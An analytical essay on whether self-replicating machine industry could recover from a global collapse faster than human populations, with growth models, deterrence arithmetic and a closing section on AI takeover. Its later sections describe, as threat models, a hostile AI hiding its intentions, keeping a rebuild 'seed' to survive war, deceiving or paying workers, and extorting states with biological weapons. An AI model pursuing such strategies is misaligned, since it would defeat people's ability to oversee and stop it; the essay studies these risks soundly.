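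Disasters alone are unlikely to explain why human populations grew so slowly on average over the long run. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a study of how people first settled Australia and New Guinea, assumes a 14 per cent chance in each generation of a catastrophe that kills about half the people in an area. With generations of 30 years, such catastrophes reduce average growth by 0.14 × ln(2)/30, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. A population that otherwise grew by 1 per cent a year would still have increased enormously. Either disasters were worse than this, or the food supply also limited growth.

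Early populations also had fewer children than the Hutterites, and more of those children died. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* estimates that Neolithic women had four to six children, largely because breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, and that at least half of the children died before maturity. If exactly half survived, six births per woman would give growth of 1.3 per cent a year by the formula above, while four would not quite replace the parents. Growth among recent hunter-gatherers was similarly sensitive to the number of births. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* compares the !Kung of southern Africa with the Hadza of Tanzania, who both had a life expectancy at birth of about 34 years. !Kung women had 4.3 children on average, and their population grew by 0.17 per cent a year. Hadza women had more children, and their population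 grew by 1.38 per cent a year.

Survivors of a modern collapse would inherit far more farmland than they needed, so if the climate still suited farming, food might not limit their numbers for several generations. They could also keep more children alive than Neolithic parents did if they remembered to wash their hands, boil water and treat diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water. Growth of 1 to 2 per cent a year seems plausible, and the Sámi record shows that 3 per cent is possible for a time. To grow this fast, survivors would still need to have much larger families than most people have now and avoid recurring epidemics like the plague.

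### Germany and Japan after 1945

The Second World War destroyed much of the housing, transport and industry of Germany and Japan, and industrial output in both countries fell to less than half its pre-war level. By the mid-1950s, West Germany and Japan were producing as much as before the war. An economy that loses half its output and regains it in ten years grows by an average of 7 per cent a year, about twice as fast as even the Hutterite population grew.

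They could do this because most of the people who knew how to run the factories were still alive. Neither country lost much more than a tenth of its population, and many companies, schools and government offices survived or soon reopened. Repairing one damaged bridge or power station could bring many idle factories back into use, so the first investments paid off quickly. Both countries also received American aid and could buy fuel, food and machines from economies that the war had not damaged.

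Post-war reconstruction is therefore a good guide to recovery when a catastrophe destroys buildings and machinery but leaves most people alive, though not to recovery from a worldwide collapse that kills nine people in ten, because no undamaged economy would be left to help and some skills might disappear. China's industrialisation is a limited precedent for a similar reason. The share of its workers in farming fell from about 80 to 25 per cent in roughly fifty years, but China could copy technology that other countries were already using.

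### Could survivors rebuild industry?

The most detailed estimate of how long reindustrialisation would take is in a draft that Luisa Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020 and later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She warns that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. The draft considers a very pessimistic case in which people fail to recover within a lifetime, lose both industry and farming, and go back to hunting and gathering. Her best-case estimate for the return of industry is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

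She expects farming to return within years if the climate is suitable, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to one, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

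Rodriguez treats industrialisation as an event with the same small chance of happening every year. In her main case, the average wait after the start of farming is 10,000 years, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000. In her pessimistic case, which assumes the Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident, the average is 90,000 years. She then estimates how much faster survivors would industrialise the second time.

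| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods and depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying all the low values together gives a recovery 2.7 times as fast as the original process, and multiplying all the high values gives one 90 times as fast. Dividing 10,000 years by these numbers gives the best-case range of 100 to 3,700 years.

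This range is too narrow because it is based on the average wait and leaves out the chance that the wait is much shorter or longer. Applying the same factors to the full span of 500 to 30,000 years gives a range of 6 to 11,000 years. Most of the acceleration also comes from the survival of institutions and values such as property rights and the scientific method, which Rodriguez herself calls very speculative. Without that factor, the best-case range becomes 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her figures are useful mainly as a reminder that recovery could take a very long time if people lost both industry and farming.

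One reader thought that Rodriguez was too pessimistic and that, after most collapses, survivors would have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years. The reader's reasons were that people now understand germs and basic physics, and that small electricity generators are everywhere. This recovery is more plausible if billions of people survive than if only a few million do, but a world with billions of survivors has avoided Rodriguez's starting point. The same reader worried that birth rates might not rise again.

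Knowledge in books would be easier to preserve than practical skills. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. In a dry climate, books could last for centuries. But people have lost skills even when examples survived. Europeans largely stopped building with concrete until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings still stood, and the people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to make seagoing canoes.

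Small groups are especially likely to lose skills. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a craft survives because a few become better. If there are only a few learners, there may be nobody who surpasses the teacher. Timothy Lee argues that the world would need decades to restart chip plants without their staff, and his argument applies even more strongly to survivors who have to grow their own food.

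Nobody has established the smallest number of people who could rebuild industry. A few hundred Hutterites founded a population of tens of thousands, but industry needs many specialists, and others have to feed them. Rodriguez expects that in a community with good tools, fertiliser and crop rotation, one farm worker could eventually support five other people. Britain had fewer than 10 million people when it began to industrialise, so several million may be enough for early industry if they can trade with one another. Modern industry probably needs many more, since Ajeya Cotra and Lee estimate that today's AI alone depends on the work of tens of millions of people.

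If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people, about 8 million would remain. Even if they forgot nothing, their numbers would have to grow a thousandfold to restore the world's population, which would take 230 years at 3 per cent a year and 690 years at 1 per cent. The survivors would probably also live in scattered groups, each too small to support much specialisation.

A shortage of easily mined fuel is less of a problem than many people fear. Miners have exhausted many of the best deposits, but a single American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, double Rodriguez's figure for British production in 1850. Surface mining doesn't require very advanced technology. Survivors far from such a mine could make charcoal from wood. Scrap metal from the cities would be easier to use than ore. Rodriguez thinks that resources would last for one recovery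 or even a few, but not for many.

Since writing the draft, Rodriguez has come to think that long-lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for thousands of years.

### Growth rates for people and for output

The growth rate of total output is the growth rate of the population plus the growth rate of output per person. If the population grew by 2 per cent a year and output per person also grew by 2 per cent, about its long-run rate in rich countries, total output would grow by 4 per cent. A comparison with machine industry should therefore use separate growth rates for population and output.

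| What grows | Growth rate (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Time to grow tenfold (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, as in England from 1450 to 1541 | 0.4 | 170 | 580 |
| People, with enough land but little medicine | 1 to 2 | 35 to 70 | 115 to 230 |
| People, at the upper limit | 3 to 4 | 17 to 23 | 58 to 77 |
| Output, with growth in both people and productivity | 3 to 4 | 17 to 23 | 58 to 77 |
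| Output, when skills and institutions survive | about 7 | 10 | 33 |

The most reasonable central assumption for population growth is 1 to 2 per cent a year, with 3 to 4 per cent as a test of the most favourable case. The 7 per cent rate for output applies only if most of the workforce has survived. If a collapse destroyed industry and killed most of the people who understood it, no steady rate would describe the recovery well, because industrial output might stay close to zero for centuries before it began to grow.

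## Machines and people rebuilding after a collapse

A fully automated industry that doubled every 1.2 years would grow a hundredfold in about eight years, while a human population growing by 3 per cent a year would need about 150 years. Hence the argument that machines could rebuild after a collapse long before people did. Machines would grow faster under almost any realistic pair of growth rates, but the argument also assumes that the surviving machines could grow at all. That assumption is much weaker, because a set of machines that lacked even one essential industry would eventually shrink.

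### The argument in five premises

In the 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Carl Shulman how hostile AI systems might take over the world. Shulman thought they might accept a war that destroyed most of their own machines, as long as a few copies of the AI survived with the equipment to rebuild. A remote site might hold a seed from which industry could regrow. He called rebuilding from such a seed "a very extreme technological demand", because chip plants have huge supply chains. With current technology, the seed would have to be very large. With better technology, it might consist of flexible equipment, like future 3D printers, that worked less well than today's specialised factories but still made more parts than it lost to decay.

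In this part of the interview, Shulman didn't say how fast people would recover. Adding a limit on human growth to his idea gives an argument with five premises:

1. A complete enough set of machines survives the collapse.
2. The machines have access to materials and energy.
3. They grow at a rate near those calculated for a fully automated economy.
4. People cannot increase their numbers by more than a few per cent a year.
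5. The machine industry does not depend on people.

If all five are true, industry will return to its earlier size decades or centuries before the human population does. The fourth has the best evidence, since even the Hutterites grew by only about 4 per cent a year, while the other four describe an industry that doesn't exist yet.

### Recovery times

If a share s of a stock survives and then grows at rate g, its recovery time is

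ln(1/s)/g

The table uses two of Binder's growth rates, 0.59 per year if industry reinvests everything and 0.32 if people consume part of the output. The rate of 0.10 is an arbitrary slow case. After a 99 per cent loss, s is 0.01 and ln(1/s) is ln(100), or 4.6. Dividing this by 0.59 gives a recovery time of 7.8 years, and dividing it by 0.03 gives 154 years.

| What recovers | Growth rate (per year) | Years after a 50% loss | After 90% | After 99% | After 99.9% |
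|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, full reinvestment | 0.59 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 12 |
| Machines, with consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 14 | 22 |
| Machines, slow case | 0.10 | 6.9 | 23 | 46 | 69 |
| People, near the upper limit | 0.03 | 23 | 77 | 154 | 230 |
| People, with little medicine | 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 460 | 690 |

Machines could start rebuilding much later than people and still recover first. If they did nothing for 140 years after a 99 per cent loss and then grew at 0.59 per year, they would recover in year 148, about six years before a population growing at 3 per cent a year. At 0.32 per year, they would recover about a year after the people. The 140-year delay is only a test of the arithmetic, because no machine would still work after standing idle for that long. With a more realistic delay of 50 years, machines would recover first even if they grew by just 5 per cent a year.

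The machines could also lose a far larger share of their number than the people and still recover first. A population that lost half its members would need 23 years to recover, growing at 3 per cent a year. In that time, industry growing at 0.59 per year would expand more than 800,000-fold, so in theory it could recover from one 800,000th of its original size.

Whether industry doubles in one year or in five matters little to this argument, as long as the surviving machines can replace everything that wears out and still have something left over for growth. If their growth rate were zero, they would never recover, and the human population would recover first.

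### When one industry is missing

A collapse that destroyed 99 per cent of all industrial plants could leave some industries with none, especially those that had few to begin with. Suppose each plant had a 1 per cent chance of surviving, independently of the others. An industry with 100 plants would have a 63 per cent chance of keeping at least one, compared with 5 per cent for an industry with five. Binder divides the American economy into 398 sectors. If each had 500 plants, the chance that every sector kept at least one would be only 7 per cent. With 1,000 plants in each, it would be 98 per cent.

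The number of plants needed depends greatly on the size of the loss. If 90 per cent of plants were lost, starting with 100 in each sector would be enough for a 99 per cent chance that at least one survives in every sector.

Real disasters would be harder on industry than this model suggests. They hit whole regions at once, and one surviving chemical plant can't make every chemical. Some equipment, such as the most advanced chip-printing machines, comes from a single company. But a good machine shop can make parts for many kinds of factory, so the survivors could rebuild some of the missing industries, especially if they accepted older methods.

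Plants also have a minimum size. If a thousandth of American industry's $34 trillion of capital survived, it would be worth $34 billion. A single plant for the most advanced chips costs $10–25 billion, roughly a third to three-quarters of that. An industry that small would have to use a simpler chip plant, and would probably have to do without other large installations too.

The AI that ran the machines might also have a minimum size. Shulman told Patel that a leading chip had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, while a very large future model might take up 80 terabytes. Running that model would take 500 to 1,000 such chips, along with power and a network to connect them. He expected AI systems to find ways to fit much of the same ability into smaller models, so this limit is less strict than the one for factories.

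Storing a complete seed in a safe place would avoid relying on luck, but nobody knows how small a complete seed could be, and one that had never run alone would probably have gaps. The research group AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI that wanted to survive without people could be confident of running its whole supply chain only if it had tried. Having robots with good hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still need a long time to learn a trade.

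### How an incomplete industry shrinks

Consider a part that every machine needs, such as a control chip. If the industry makes a new parts each year for every one in use, and a fraction d of the parts in use fails each year, the number of working machines K can change no faster than

dK/dt = (a − d) × K

Parts that last five years on average fail at a rate of about 0.2 per year. To grow at 0.59 per year, the industry must make 0.79 new parts a year for each part in use. If it makes only 0.1, it shrinks by about 10 per cent a year. If it makes none, 37 per cent of the machines still work after five years, 14 per cent after ten and 2 per cent after twenty. The same condition applies separately to every essential part, because extra steel can't replace missing chips.

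Salvaged parts could hide the problem for a while. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 robots survive and recover 40,000 working control chips from wrecked machines, but cannot make new ones. If the robots multiply at 0.59 per year, a count in the second year would show a rapid recovery. The spare chips run out after 2.3 years, when there are about 40,000 robots. The number then falls, passing 10,000 about nine years after the collapse and continuing to drop.

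The robots would do better to delay growth. If they kept their number at 10,000, they would need only 2,000 chips a year, and the spares would last for 20 years. They could use that time to build a simple chip plant. An industry with a large enough stock of spares could therefore wait 20 years, grow for eight, and still recover far sooner than people, who would need 154 years.

The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, according to an essay by AI Impacts, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. They might last considerably longer if robots kept them cool and clean and never ran them at full power. A reader objected that the essay overstates such difficulties because it doesn't consider how an AI would try to solve them.

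A recovering industry could also make chips with slower methods that today's companies would reject as too expensive for ordinary production. An electron beam can draw extremely fine patterns without the complicated optics of the newest printing machines, but it draws them one line at a time. An industry with decades to spare could build many of these slow machines, though it would still need pure silicon, chemicals and precise control equipment for them.

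### Delays and failures that spread

Industries that survived in the wrong proportions would slow recovery but not prevent it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a fast-growing economy approaches the same maximum growth rate whatever mix of industries it starts with. If 1 per cent of most industries survived but only 0.1 per cent of power stations, electricity supply would have to grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the extra tenfold growth would take about four years.

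Binder's rates also assume that materials and equipment arrive within weeks or months. After a collapse, wrecked bridges and ports could delay deliveries much longer. Even at the slowest rate in his lag calculations, 0.46 per year, recovery from a 99 per cent loss would take only ten years. But early growth could be faster than he calculates, because survivors would repair damaged plants before building new ones. A small industry would probably also have more roads and buildings than it could use.

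A failure that stopped every machine at once would be more serious. Many power stations need outside electricity and working computers to restart. The computers also need power, and the robots need both power and computers. Solar panels with batteries could power the restart because they don't depend on a grid. Many rooftop systems switch off when the grid fails, but a capable robot could rewire them. After a nuclear war, smoke might block much of the sunlight for years, and machines would then need another power source, such as wind or rivers.

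Even if the machines were undamaged, their software could fail everywhere at once, because a fault in something that all copies of an AI system share could stop every copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that AI systems of the same family often share weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training equipment and computers. As an example of how many copies may run at once, it cites OpenAI's report of about 10,000 AI agents working on one mathematical problem in September 2026.

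In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, such systems recover when people restore them or when they can restore themselves. If they can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI, because fewer people remain to repair it. The model doesn't cover how often shared failures happen or how long repairs take, but it includes a problem that a growth rate calculated from factories leaves out. If a million undamaged robots all run the same broken program and no working copy is left, their growth rate is zero until somebody repairs the program. Keeping older versions on separate, disconnected computers would reduce this danger cheaply.

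### Scrap metal and stored knowledge

The ruins of an industrial civilisation would contain most of the metal needed to rebuild it. Hundreds of millions of tonnes of copper are now in use, and nearly all of it would still be there if a collapse wrecked 99 per cent of the world's machines and buildings. Much of it is almost pure metal in cables and motors. Scrap steel is richer in iron than any ore, and melting scrap aluminium takes roughly a twentieth of the electricity needed to smelt new aluminium.

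Using scrap would raise the growth rate only slightly, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. The greater benefit is that the seed could be smaller. Robots that used scrap would need no copper mine in Chile and no ships to bring the metal, and they could put off building mills and smelters until their numbers had grown a good deal.

Stripping buildings for materials would gain little today because people still use most of them. After a collapse that killed most people, empty office blocks would become a source of steel, copper and glass.

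Some materials would be harder to recover. Rare metals are spread in small amounts across millions of devices, and copper that gets into molten steel weakens it and is difficult to remove. Chips are useful only if they survive intact, because melting them down recovers the silicon but destroys the circuits. Scrap would therefore help least with chipmaking, the hardest industry to rebuild. Scrap would make rebuilding easier than the first industrialisation, but it wouldn't give machines an advantage over people, because human survivors could use it too.

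Machines would have a clearer advantage in keeping knowledge. Shulman compared a compact seed to dense digital storage, which can replace an enormous library of physical books. Earlier in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he noted that an AI copied onto a new chip is immediately as capable as every other copy, whereas a child has to learn everything from the beginning. A trained AI could also preserve practical skills that no book contains, but only if it had learned them before the collapse. Preserving them would answer much of Timothy Lee's worry about restarting chip plants without their staff.

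### If industry still needs some people

The fifth premise, that the machine industry does not depend on people, is false today because AI systems probably need the work of tens of millions of people. A collapse that killed 99 per cent of people would leave perhaps a few hundred thousand of those workers, scattered around the world and mostly busy finding food.

In an essay from January 2026, Cotra argues that better AI would not by itself make machines independent of people. Even if AI systems could build and maintain power stations, people might still be doing that work. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build enough robots before the grid failed. Independence therefore depends on which jobs machines do at the time of the collapse, as well as which jobs they could do. Cotra expects companies in the AI industry to hand over such jobs within a couple of years once machines can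 do them. She thinks AI able to survive and grow without people might exist within five years.

She also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how important the remaining people are. Neither the machine growth rate nor the human one would describe recovery well then. If an industry at full size needs only 5 per cent of the population, and a collapse destroys 99 per cent of both machines and people, the survivors could staff at most 20 per cent of the old industry, even if they all worked in it. Growing at 0.59 per year, the machines would reach that limit in five or six years, after which industry could grow only as fast as the workforce. It would be back at full size when the population reached 5 per cent of its earlier level, which takes 54 years at 3 per cent growth and 161 years at 1 per cent.

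This example is generous, because it leaves nobody to grow food by hand or look after children. But it also assumes that automation makes no progress for half a century. If the surviving AI could automate the remaining jobs in that time, the limit on industry would end much earlier. If industry needed only 1 per cent of the population to begin with, there would be just enough survivors and no limit. Needing a few people can therefore have no effect on industry's recovery after a moderate loss, but determine how fast it recovers after a very large one.

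### Whether the comparison is fair

People can restore production before they restore their numbers, so comparing machine counts with population counts understates how well people could recover. If a collapse destroyed half of industry but left the workforce alive, people could rebuild it in about ten years, as West Germany and Japan did after 1945. Machines growing at 0.59 per year would take a little over one year. That difference is large, but much smaller than the difference between 8 years and 154.

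After a loss of most people, total output might grow by 3 to 4 per cent a year at best, so recovery from a 99 per cent loss would take 115 to 154 years. It could take far longer if the survivors forgot how to run industry. Machines would still recover their output far faster, provided that they are complete.

The comparison also treats people and machines as rivals, although survivors might own the machines. If a collapse destroyed 99 per cent of both, each survivor would still have as much industry as before. After 7.8 years of growth at 0.59 a year, total output would be back at its earlier level, but the population would have grown by only about a quarter, so output per person would be almost 80 times what it was before the collapse. The survivors would presumably consume some of this output, which would slow growth a little, but they would still become rich long before their population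 recovered.

Survivors with robot nurses and plenty of food could raise large families more easily than anyone in history, but they might not want to. As Shulman remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the richest and most educated populations have too few children to replace themselves. If the survivors made the same choice, their population would still be small after 154 years, and it would be odd to call this a failure of human recovery. The argument matters in practice mainly when someone other than the survivors controls the machines, or when only a few of the survivors do.

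### Four cases

The argument applies differently depending on whether a disaster hits people, machines, both or neither.

With full automation, machines would multiply faster than people even without a collapse. Growing at 0.59 per year, industry would expand a hundredfold in 7.8 years, while the world's population would rise by about 7 per cent at its present rate. A collapse that destroyed 99 per cent of the machines would only set this growth back by 7.8 years.

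A disaster might hit only the machines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a fully automated world in which the AI stops working, for example because it has changed itself to receive unlimited reward without doing its job. Robot factories and specialized computers would still be standing, but people could not run or maintain them without the AI. They would have to rebuild older kinds of equipment with their own labour, and might fall back to primitive technology amid violent conflict.

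After a generation of full automation, few people would still know how to run a factory, so post-war Germany and Japan are a poor guide to this case. Food would be the most urgent problem. If 1 per cent of the machines still worked, industry might recover in eight years, but people can't wait that long for tractors and fertiliser. A disaster that destroyed only machines could therefore soon kill most people as well. Societies where people still ran some farms and power stations would be much safer.

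A pandemic could kill most people without damaging any machines. If industry were fully independent of human labour, it would not need to recover, and if 99 per cent of people died, each survivor would have a hundred times as much industry as before. Today, however, power stations and chip plants would stop within days or weeks for lack of staff, and the machines would slowly decay while the survivors struggled to keep a few of them going.

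If nobody survived, the formula would give no finite recovery time for people. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes a "von Neumann's Ark" for this situation, a self-repairing and self-copying AI that would continue civilisation and might recreate people from stored DNA. The paper lists what such a machine would have to do but does not explain how to build one. Even if it worked, machines alone would have to raise the first children, who would need about 20 years to grow up.

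A nuclear war could destroy most people and most machines together. The table of recovery times fits this case best, but the first premise is also hardest to meet here, because war would wreck the specialised plants that industry has fewest of. Shulman's account of how robot industry would first grow depends on people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that manual labour would be scarcest at first, and that an AI could direct untrained workers through phones and headsets to build the early robots. Car factories now make more than 60 million cars a year, and he calculated that the same mass would be enough for a billion human-sized robots.

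If 1 per cent of the car factories survived, they would build about 10 million robots a year, compared with about 80 million human survivors. This estimate assumes that the factories still had suppliers, which is unlikely so soon after a war. But it suggests how people and machines might recover together when neither could alone. The AI would supply technical knowledge that most survivors lacked, and people would do the repairs that robots could not.

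In his debate with Cotra, Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he doubted that people would accept it. Survivors of a war might be more willing if the AI could show them how to restart the water supply. A joint recovery would take longer than the 7.8 years in the table because it would depend on a small, hungry workforce, but it could still take much less than 154 years. It is the only fast recovery possible before machines can do every essential job themselves.

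## What fast machine recovery would mean for conflict and human control

A side whose industry could recover from a war in ten years would have less to fear from that war than a side that needed a century. The same fast growth could let a state overtake its rivals in peacetime, and it would end AI systems' dependence on human workers. It could also help people survive disasters that would otherwise set them back for generations.

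### Deterrence when one side rebuilds faster

Nuclear deterrence works because each side would lose far more from a war than it could gain. If one side can recover much faster than the other, it would lose much less from the same destruction.

Suppose a war destroys 99 per cent of each side's output, which would otherwise have stayed constant. Output then grows back at rate g and reaches its old level after T years. The total shortfall, measured in years of pre-war output, is

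T − 0.99/g

At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the side takes 7.8 years to recover and loses about 6 years of output. At 0.03 per year, it takes 154 years and loses about 120 years of output.

Suppose the two sides are in a dispute, and either would lose two years of output by backing down. If neither backs down, there is some risk of war. Standing firm is worthwhile only if the probability of war, multiplied by the loss from war, is less than two years of output.

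| Growth rate after the war (per year) | Loss from backing down | Loss from war | Highest risk of war worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 2 years | 6 years | 33% |
| 0.03 | 2 years | 120 years | 1.7% |

If the risk of war is 10 per cent, a side that stands firm loses an average of 0.6 years if it is the faster side and 12 years if it is the slower. The slower side should back down, and the faster side knows this. Leaders may care less about losses a century away, but this narrows the gap between the two sides without closing it. If they discount future output by 3 per cent a year, the highest risk worth running is about 36 per cent for the faster side and 6 per cent for the slower.

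The example counts only output and leaves out the deaths of most people on both sides. A government that cares about its population would therefore gain much less confidence from its robots than the table implies. The argument applies best to an AI system with no population to protect, which is the case Shulman discussed with Patel. He thought mutual destruction might deter such a system very little if it had a seed to rebuild from. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so the resulting AI would probably not care much whether any particular copy survived.

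Shulman also argued that rival AI systems would have a reason to be cautious about fighting each other. A lion that fights a neighbour may get rid of one competitor, but it risks its life and leaves the other lions better off. Similarly, if several groups of AI systems were competing and two destroyed each other, the rest would benefit.

Doubts about the seed weaken the threat further. Suppose the war has a 10 per cent chance of wiping out an essential industry, in which case the machines recover no faster than people. The faster side's expected loss then rises from 6 years to over 17, and the highest risk it should run falls from 33 to 11 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, the highest risk falls to 3 per cent. An enemy could create such doubts by targeting chip plants, which are few, large and hard to hide. A state that imports chips or machine tools could also lose its supply before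 any war begins, because its suppliers may stop selling to a country that threatens them.

The most dangerous time might be before the seed is finished. A rival that expects to be unable to resist threats in five years has a reason to attack now, while a war would still hurt both sides equally. The prospect of unequal recovery could therefore cause a war even if the faster-recovering side never planned to start one.

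### Outgrowing rivals

A state with a self-replicating industry might gain power over others without threatening them. If two states start out equal and one reinvests a larger share of its output, the ratio of their sizes after t years is

e^((g₁ − g₂)t)

where g₁ and g₂ are their growth rates. If full reinvestment gives growth of 0.8 per year, a state that reinvests half grows at 0.4. After two years, the state that reinvests everything is 2.2 times as large as the other, and after five years it is more than seven times as large. If the slower state noticed after one year and began to reinvest everything too, the ratio would stay at 1.5.

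Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. He adds that a country with few people but a large automated industry could have more firepower than a much more populous country without one.

As long as both states grow at the same constant rate, though, the leader's share of their combined output doesn't change. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth itself sped up as an economy became larger. He uses the formula

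Y(t) = Y(0)/(1 − kY(0)t)

where Y is output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any time is k times output, so the larger economy also grows faster. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and another with 40, and k is such that the larger one grows at 10 per cent a year at first. After five years, their outputs are 120 and 60. After nine years, they are 600 and 100, and the leader's advantage has risen from 1.5-fold to sixfold.

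The formula predicts infinite output after ten years, so it can't hold for long. It also assumes that a larger economy improves its technology faster. In Binder's model with fixed technology, a country twice as large does not grow faster. Davidson's argument therefore depends on learning and research, which are harder to predict than the output of factories.

Davidson calls his argument speculative and raises several objections to it. Countries that trade with each other would grow together, so the rest of the world, with about three-quarters of world output, could outgrow the United States. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent, which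 fits an eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. But Britain started from a much smaller share, and other countries later copied its methods and overtook it.

No country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. An economy growing at 0.59 per year would make up that loss in less than two years, so a determined state might accept it, or cut its ties gradually. But a country without its own supply of advanced chips could not grow at that rate after cutting itself off, because the missing parts would slow its growth as well as reduce its output.

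Davidson is least sure about copying. Other countries can take apart a robot they have bought, and Chinese developers have already copied and improved on American methods of training AI. American AI companies would also earn more by selling their systems to foreign factories than by keeping them at home. If American AI taught German workers to build robots with German machines, those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. Davidson thinks a coalition trying to outgrow authoritarian countries or a small group that had seized power might block them.

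A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected copying to slow down once AI systems replaced human researchers, because there would be no human employees to leak secrets and no jobs for human spies to take. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a strict trade embargo. Those conditions would be hard to meet, since other countries would have strong reasons to do one or the other. Even if no research secrets leaked, other countries could still take apart exported robots to learn how to copy them.

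In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. Economies have usually taken about 30 years to double, but an economy's size is a poor measure of its technology. American output is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, yet British technology is not 90 years behind. Twice the output would buy twice as many weapons, but it would produce a technological lead only if the larger country spent the extra output on research and kept the results to itself.

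Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines one that controls nearly all advanced AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else owns about $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would own more than everyone else combined after nine months. If its capital doubled every year, that would take nine years. Other companies would probably have comparable AI long before then, and governments would have time to step in.

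Resources in space could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest would stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. Davidson isn't sure that a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources, especially if others saw what was at stake.

### Why restraint is hard

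If fast growth brings military power, a state that grows slowly depends on the restraint of its neighbours. Binder argues that if the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI, and the temptation to automate would remain for as long as the agreement lasted.

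Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments could win the race to build industry even if they lose the race to develop AI. They can hold down consumption more easily than elected governments and so reinvest more of their output, and an economy that reinvests everything grows much faster than one that reinvests half. But the Soviet Union invested a large share of its output for decades without overtaking the United States, partly because it ran short of workers to move from farms to factories. A fully automated economy would not have that problem, though it could still build the wrong things.

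Shulman thinks a clear lead might make restraint easier. A country one or two years ahead could put off building a robot army and still have time to respond if others started building one. The pressure to build is greatest when rivals are nearly level. An agreement to hold back would also be easier to check than one about software, because a country can't double its power stations in secret. Restraint is possible between a few large states that watch one another closely, but Binder is right that it would need constant enforcement.

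### AI that no longer needs people

Today an AI system that turned on its developers would still need people to keep its power stations, mines and chip plants running. People who wanted to stop it could refuse to work, cut off the electricity or destroy the data centres, though this would do great harm. A self-replicating industry would remove most of these options, because AI-run machines could maintain and expand themselves without human workers.

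Shulman expects that a hostile AI would have good reason to hide its intentions and wait, because people who believed their AI was safe would build robots and power plants for it, especially if they feared falling behind another country. They might discover the problem only when an automated army ignored an order. Forethought's note on the industrial explosion concludes that, other things being equal, faster industrial growth would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure.

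AI's need for human workers gives people only limited protection, even now. A strike would work only if people knew they needed one and acted together. An AI could pay people to work for it or deceive them about who employed them. In Shulman's account, it could also offer advanced technology to a government that was behind in the race, in exchange for factories and data centres. It might even extort countries by threatening them with biological weapons, which take far less equipment to make than nuclear ones.

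Being able to manage without people doesn't give a machine a reason to harm them. In 2023, Shulman put the chance of a violent AI takeover at about one in four or one in five. One reason he didn't put it higher was that AI systems would find a takeover very hard to prepare. They would have to keep producing work that satisfied their human evaluators, including plans for preventing AI revolts. Researchers could also test them with staged opportunities to misbehave. How dangerous it is to let AI manage without people therefore depends on how well developers can check what their systems are trying to do. If the checks are poor, it would be safer to leave some essential work to people.

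The same independence could help human rulers dominate other people. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Binder thinks full automation could make every state resemble those whose rulers live on oil income and can ignore their people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by whoever controls very advanced AI as a separate risk from a takeover by the AI itself. Oil wealth does not always end democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Norway's example suggests that a country should settle who owns the machines, and who can remove the people in charge of them, before full automation arrives.

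### Crowding out without hostile intent

Machines could harm people just by using land and energy that people need. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place generates about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $105,000 at three cents per kilowatt-hour. A good wheat crop on the same hectare might sell for $2,000. Even if panels and upkeep took nine-tenths of the solar income, the solar company could pay five times as much for the land as the farmer could earn from it. Food would then become more expensive unless farmers learned to grow it on less land.

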